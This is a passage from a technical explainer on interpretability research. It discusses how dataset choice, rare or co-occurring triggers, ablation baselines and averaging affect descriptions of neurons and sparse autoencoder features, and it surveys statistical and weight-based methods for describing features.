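The paper gives two main causes: common corpora cover only narrow slices of the possible English sentences, and BERT's internal representations place sentences with similar meanings close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Suppose song titles lie at 0.9 along some direction, historical dates at 0.8 and cooking questions at 0.7. The top ten sentences will all be song titles in a corpus that contains all three, and all dates in a corpus without song titles. Both lists show a clear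 pattern, although the direction is not specific to either subject. The paper also considers annotator error, since people can see patterns in sentences that have little in common.

A unit can show different patterns in different corpora without being disjunctive. In this example, the unit's activation declines gradually from one subject to the next, and may keep declining through dozens of others. Sampling from every activation band within each corpus would help distinguish such a unit from one that responds strongly to two triggers and weakly to anything else.

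### Scores in newer models

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how well scores carry over between corpora for sparse autoencoder features in two newer language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model described each feature and another scored the description. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

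A reliability of 1 means that each feature gets the same score in every run. At 0, a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next. Estimates of reliability can fall slightly below 0 by chance. Of their four scores, the table covers the simulation score that Bills and colleagues introduced and "detection", which measures how well a language model can use the description to pick out texts that activate the feature.

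| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Changing the corpus made the scores unreliable, but so did drawing new examples from the same corpus. Much of the instability is therefore probably sampling noise. Each corpus sample had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, so a feature active on one sequence in a thousand would have had about ten examples. Larger samples might well give steadier scores.

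Real differences between corpora may explain part of the instability, since a feature for program code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text. Even there, the two lists of the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped less than two random lists would.

These results are about scores and don't show whether features seem to mean different things on different corpora, as BERT's neurons did. The descriptions remained similar by automatic measures even when their scores changed a lot. The descriptions may have been stable, or the measures may have been too coarse to detect important differences.

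The choice of corpus can also affect which features a sparse autoencoder learns. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on random or unfamiliar data often learn artifacts of the dataset, and proposes training them on text that the language model itself generates. This should bring the training data closer to what the language model has learned, but kinds of text that it rarely generates will also be rare in that data.

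### A trigger that almost never occurs

Suppose a unit is equally active whenever A or B is present, and A and B never occur together. In a dataset of a million texts, the unit is active on 1,000, of which 990 contain A and 10 contain B. The description "A" then has an overlap of 990/1,000 = 0.99. Changing how common A and B are changes the score:

| Texts with A | Texts with B | Overlap of "A" | Correlation of "A" |
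|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The unit and its description are the same in every row, so a score of 0.99 shows that other triggers were rare in that dataset, not that the unit has only one trigger.

A dataset may also contain no examples of a trigger. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for samples from an activation band, so a sample of a million texts has about a 37% chance of missing a trigger that occurs in one text in a million.

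Reversing the calculation gives a limit on what the sample could have missed. Suppose someone checks every activating text in a sample of n texts, and the description covers them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so with 95% confidence, at most about three in every n texts activate the unit without fitting the description. If the sample had a million texts, ten million similar texts could still include about 30 such exceptions.

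This limit applies only to texts from the same distribution. A trigger that occurs once in ten million web pages may occur in half the questions from one specialist, and anyone who knows the trigger can activate the unit at will.

A unit may also have many rare triggers. If it has 1,000, each present in one text in a million, a sample of a million texts will contain about 632 of them and miss the other 368. About 368 of those 632 will appear exactly once. If many of the triggers found in a sample appear only once, others are probably missing from it.

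### Triggers that always occur together

A larger sample helps with rare triggers, but not with triggers that never occur separately. Suppose every photograph in a dataset has both snow and skis or neither. A unit that responds only to snow, one that responds only to skis, one that responds to either and one that needs both can then have identical activations on every photograph. All four descriptions would get the same score, however many photographs the dataset contained.

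Separating the conditions requires photographs of skis without snow or snow without skis. Real examples, such as skis in a shop window, are best because the training data may have included similar images. If there are none, one can paste skis onto a lawn, but the pasted edges and the odd combination may also affect the unit. If the unit stays off, it may respond only when snow is present, or it may fail to detect skis in such a picture. Pasting skis in the same way onto a snowy field without skis would help distinguish these explanations.

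*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models develop during training, recommends testing interpretations under controlled changes to the data distribution that preserve the proposed mechanism and break competing shortcuts. This principle is good but hard to apply when the proposed mechanism depends on conditions that always occur together.

If the goal is to predict the unit's activation on photographs from the same source, "snow with skis" is a sufficient description, and there is no need to separate snow from skis. A claim that snow causes the activation needs evidence from inputs where the two appear separately, and a researcher should state whether those inputs were natural or artificial.

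### Choosing a realistic baseline

Ablations and attributions with a baseline raise a similar problem, because their results depend on what replaces the part under study. The table shows how much the "chess or Portuguese" unit's activation drops on a Portuguese text about chess when both of its conditions are replaced with zeros, dataset averages or the values from a random text. Each condition is present in 1% of the example dataset, while all four combinations of the two conditions being present or absent are equally common in the balanced dataset.

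| Replacement | Drop, example dataset | Drop, balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0 |
| Values from a random text | 0.98 on average | 0.25 on average |

In the balanced dataset, each condition averages 0.5. When both are replaced with that average, the unit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 1 and stays fully on, although no text has a value of 0.5 for either condition. Random values produce only a small average drop because three-quarters of the texts activate the unit anyway. All these figures are correct, but only replacing both conditions with zero tests what happens when neither holds.

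Zero is a sensible choice here because it means the condition is absent. It is less suitable for a neuron whose activation ranges from 4 to 6 on real inputs, because later layers have never received a zero from that neuron. The average, 5, is at least within that range, but the averages of several neurons may form a combination that no real input produces.

A value taken from another input is realistic on its own, but may not be realistic alongside the rest of the original input. If we replace only the snow in a photograph with something from another image, we may again get skis on a lawn. Replacing snow and skis together avoids this but doesn't separate their effects. One compromise is to take replacements from inputs that differ from the original as little as possible apart from the feature being tested, such as an English translation of a Portuguese text. Running the test with several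 plausible replacements also shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of replacement.

Researchers disagree about how seriously unrealistic internal states undermine the results. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that replacing activations along a single direction can change a model's output through a normally dormant pathway, so the direction may look important even though the model doesn't normally use it for the task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

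### What an average can hide

Even with a suitable baseline, an average over many inputs can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes the general problem. If an intervention has a large effect on one part of a dataset and none on the rest, the average effect is still positive, so a researcher may conclude that the intervention works on the whole dataset.

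In one case, an autoencoder feature seemed important for completing sentences with the name of the person who receives something. Its activations showed that it was involved only when the giver's name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to", and not when the sentence began "Mary and John". In another case, adding a direction to a model's activations made the model more likely, on average, to express a belief in gun rights, but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the examples.

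Averaging attributions can hide a disjunction in the same way. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of neither condition, give these scores for chess on the texts in the example dataset that activate each unit:

| Unit | Scores for chess | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 on 990 texts, 0 on 990, 0.5 on 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| AND | 0.5 on 10 texts | 0.5 | 0 |

The averages are identical, but the individual scores show that chess was fully responsible for about half of the OR unit's activations and contributed nothing to most of the others.

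In the comments on the note, its author recommends reporting the variance along with the average. If one already has reason to suspect a factor, such as the order of the names, one can also measure how much of the variance it explains. Trying many factors until one fits risks finding a pattern by chance. One can also remove examples until the variance is small, but the author warns that this is hard to do without the same risk.

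### Several corpora and newly written texts

The simplest remedy is to repeat the inspection on several corpora and report each result separately. Pooling them would again make the scores depend on how much text comes from each. A specialised corpus can also reveal a trigger with much less text. If a trigger occurs in one web text in 100,000 but in a quarter of the texts in a specialised corpus, 20 random texts from that corpus have a 99.7% chance of including it. Choosing the right corpus takes some idea of what the trigger might be, so it helps to use several that differ in language, subject and format.

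Newly written texts can test whether a trigger works outside the examples that revealed it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collect 15 short excerpts that activate a feature. They then ask a language model to write ten similar texts, without describing the feature to it. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activate it.

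They applied this test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People who didn't know where each text came from judged that 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged the same of 83% of actual activating texts, so poor generation probably didn't cause most of the failures.

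Low sensitivity can mean that a feature responds to a narrower condition than its examples suggest, or that it arbitrarily misses some cases. The study tested a feature only if it had at least 15 examples in two million tokens and at least 90% of its shortened excerpts activated it. These requirements excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature autoencoder, including rare ones and many that need a long context.

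This test also finds few new triggers, because the generator imitates the examples it receives. Asking for texts on very different subjects tests the unit on a wider range of inputs, but the results then depend on what the generator happens to write.

### Bounds on a description's score

Statistics can quantify some of the uncertainty. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats describing a unit as the reverse of training a classifier, since it looks for a human concept that matches a given unit instead of a model that matches a given concept. In both cases, a good match on a sample may partly be luck, especially after a search through many candidates.

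They assume that the candidate concepts form a finite set and that the inputs are independent samples from the distribution of interest. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every candidate's score is at most

√(ln(2 × number of candidates / δ) / (2 × effective sample size)).

The effective sample size is the whole dataset for accuracy, but for overlap it is only the number of inputs that activate the unit, fit the description, or both. With 1,000 candidate descriptions and 50,000 inputs, the error in accuracy is at most about 0.01 at 95% confidence.

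Estimating overlap accurately takes far more data for a sparse unit. In the dataset with 990 activations from A and 10 from B, only 1,000 of the million texts count toward the estimate for "A", so the maximum error is about 0.07. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 53,000 such texts, or 53 million texts in total.

Even with that much data, the bound would only confirm that the overlap of "A" is close to 0.99 for this distribution, not reveal the missing trigger. It protects against a score that is high by chance, but it doesn't cover other distributions or a better description that wasn't among the candidates.

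Yan and colleagues also measure how much the chosen description varies:

1. Draw 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, each as large as the original.
2. Choose the best description for each.
3. Starting with the most frequent description, add descriptions to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

In one test, this procedure, called bootstrapping, took only about 30% more time than a single run, because the network processes each input only once. The table shows how often the most frequent description was chosen and the average number of descriptions needed to cover 90% of the runs. NetDissect compares activations with labelled image regions, while CLIP-Dissect uses a model that matches images with text.

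| Image model | CLIP-Dissect: most frequent | CLIP-Dissect: number needed | NetDissect: most frequent | NetDissect: number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

A single label therefore often depends partly on which images happen to be in the dataset. Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. Their proof assumes that this concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds all the others by some margin. The bound rises with more data or a larger margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same inputs, so the bound may be too high.

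For a disjunctive unit, the set of descriptions can be misleadingly small. Suppose the candidates include "A" and "B" but not "A or B", and the unit has 1,000 activations. If 520 come from A and 480 from B, "B" will win about 10% of the runs, and the set will probably contain both. If the split is 600 to 400, "A" will win practically every run, so the description will be stable even though it misses the 40% of activations that B causes. Bootstrapping also can't produce any input that the original dataset lacks.

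### Descriptions from weights

A network's weights don't depend on the dataset used to inspect it, so they can point to triggers that the dataset lacks. For example, the OR unit's formula shows that either condition is enough to activate the unit, even if nobody has recorded an activation. In a large network, though, the inputs to such a formula are harder to interpret.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, introduce WeightLens, which describes the features of transcoders, the sparse substitutes for feed-forward layers. It starts with the earliest layer and works forwards:

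1. Multiply the feature's incoming weights by the list of numbers that represents each token in the model's vocabulary. Keep the tokens with unusually high results.
2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on each of these tokens alone, and keep only those that activate the feature.

The method assumes that unusually strong connections are meaningful and that a true trigger token activates a feature without any context. It treats a token that occurs once in a billion words the same as a common one. But it would miss a feature that responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, and it cannot directly represent a condition such as "the text is in Portuguese".

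WeightLens found descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, text generated from these descriptions generally activated the features at least as well as text generated from descriptions based on top examples. The WeightLens descriptions did worse on a test of whether a feature is active mainly on inputs that fit its description, probably because many features also respond to context.

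For one feature in Gemma 2 2B, a description based on examples and one based on weights each missed a trigger that the other found. The description from examples, published on the website Neuronpedia, says that the feature responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. WeightLens, which works from the weights, found that the single word "receptor" activates it, and many of its strongly activating texts do contain that word. The weights also connect the feature to words such as "plots" and "plotted", but the validation step discarded these because they do not activate the feature on their own.

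The weights of a transcoder also depend partly on data, because they come from training on a corpus. To reduce the number of meaningless connections, earlier work adjusted the weights based on how often features are active together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that this makes the result depend on the dataset again.

Their other method, CircuitLens, uses both data and weights. It samples from a feature's whole activation range, traces each activation to earlier features and attention heads, and clusters the inputs that share the same sources. Its descriptions from 24 million tokens were competitive with, and sometimes better than, those from a method that used top-activating examples from 2.3 billion tokens. CircuitLens's own results were still best with the larger dataset.

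Descriptions can also come from the direction a feature adds to the model's state. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a language model that turns this direction into words. The language model described one feature as "forever", which was consistently the token that activated the feature most, while Neuronpedia's description was the broader "lasting, enduring, eternal states". This is one of several examples the researchers selected, so it doesn't show how often such descriptions are better.

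Because these methods don't need activating examples, they can suggest inputs to try when a feature has none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied a feature that was considered dead, meaning it never seemed to activate. The words its weights promote in the model's output suggested that it was about gaming, players and game mechanics. The researchers used that description to activate it.
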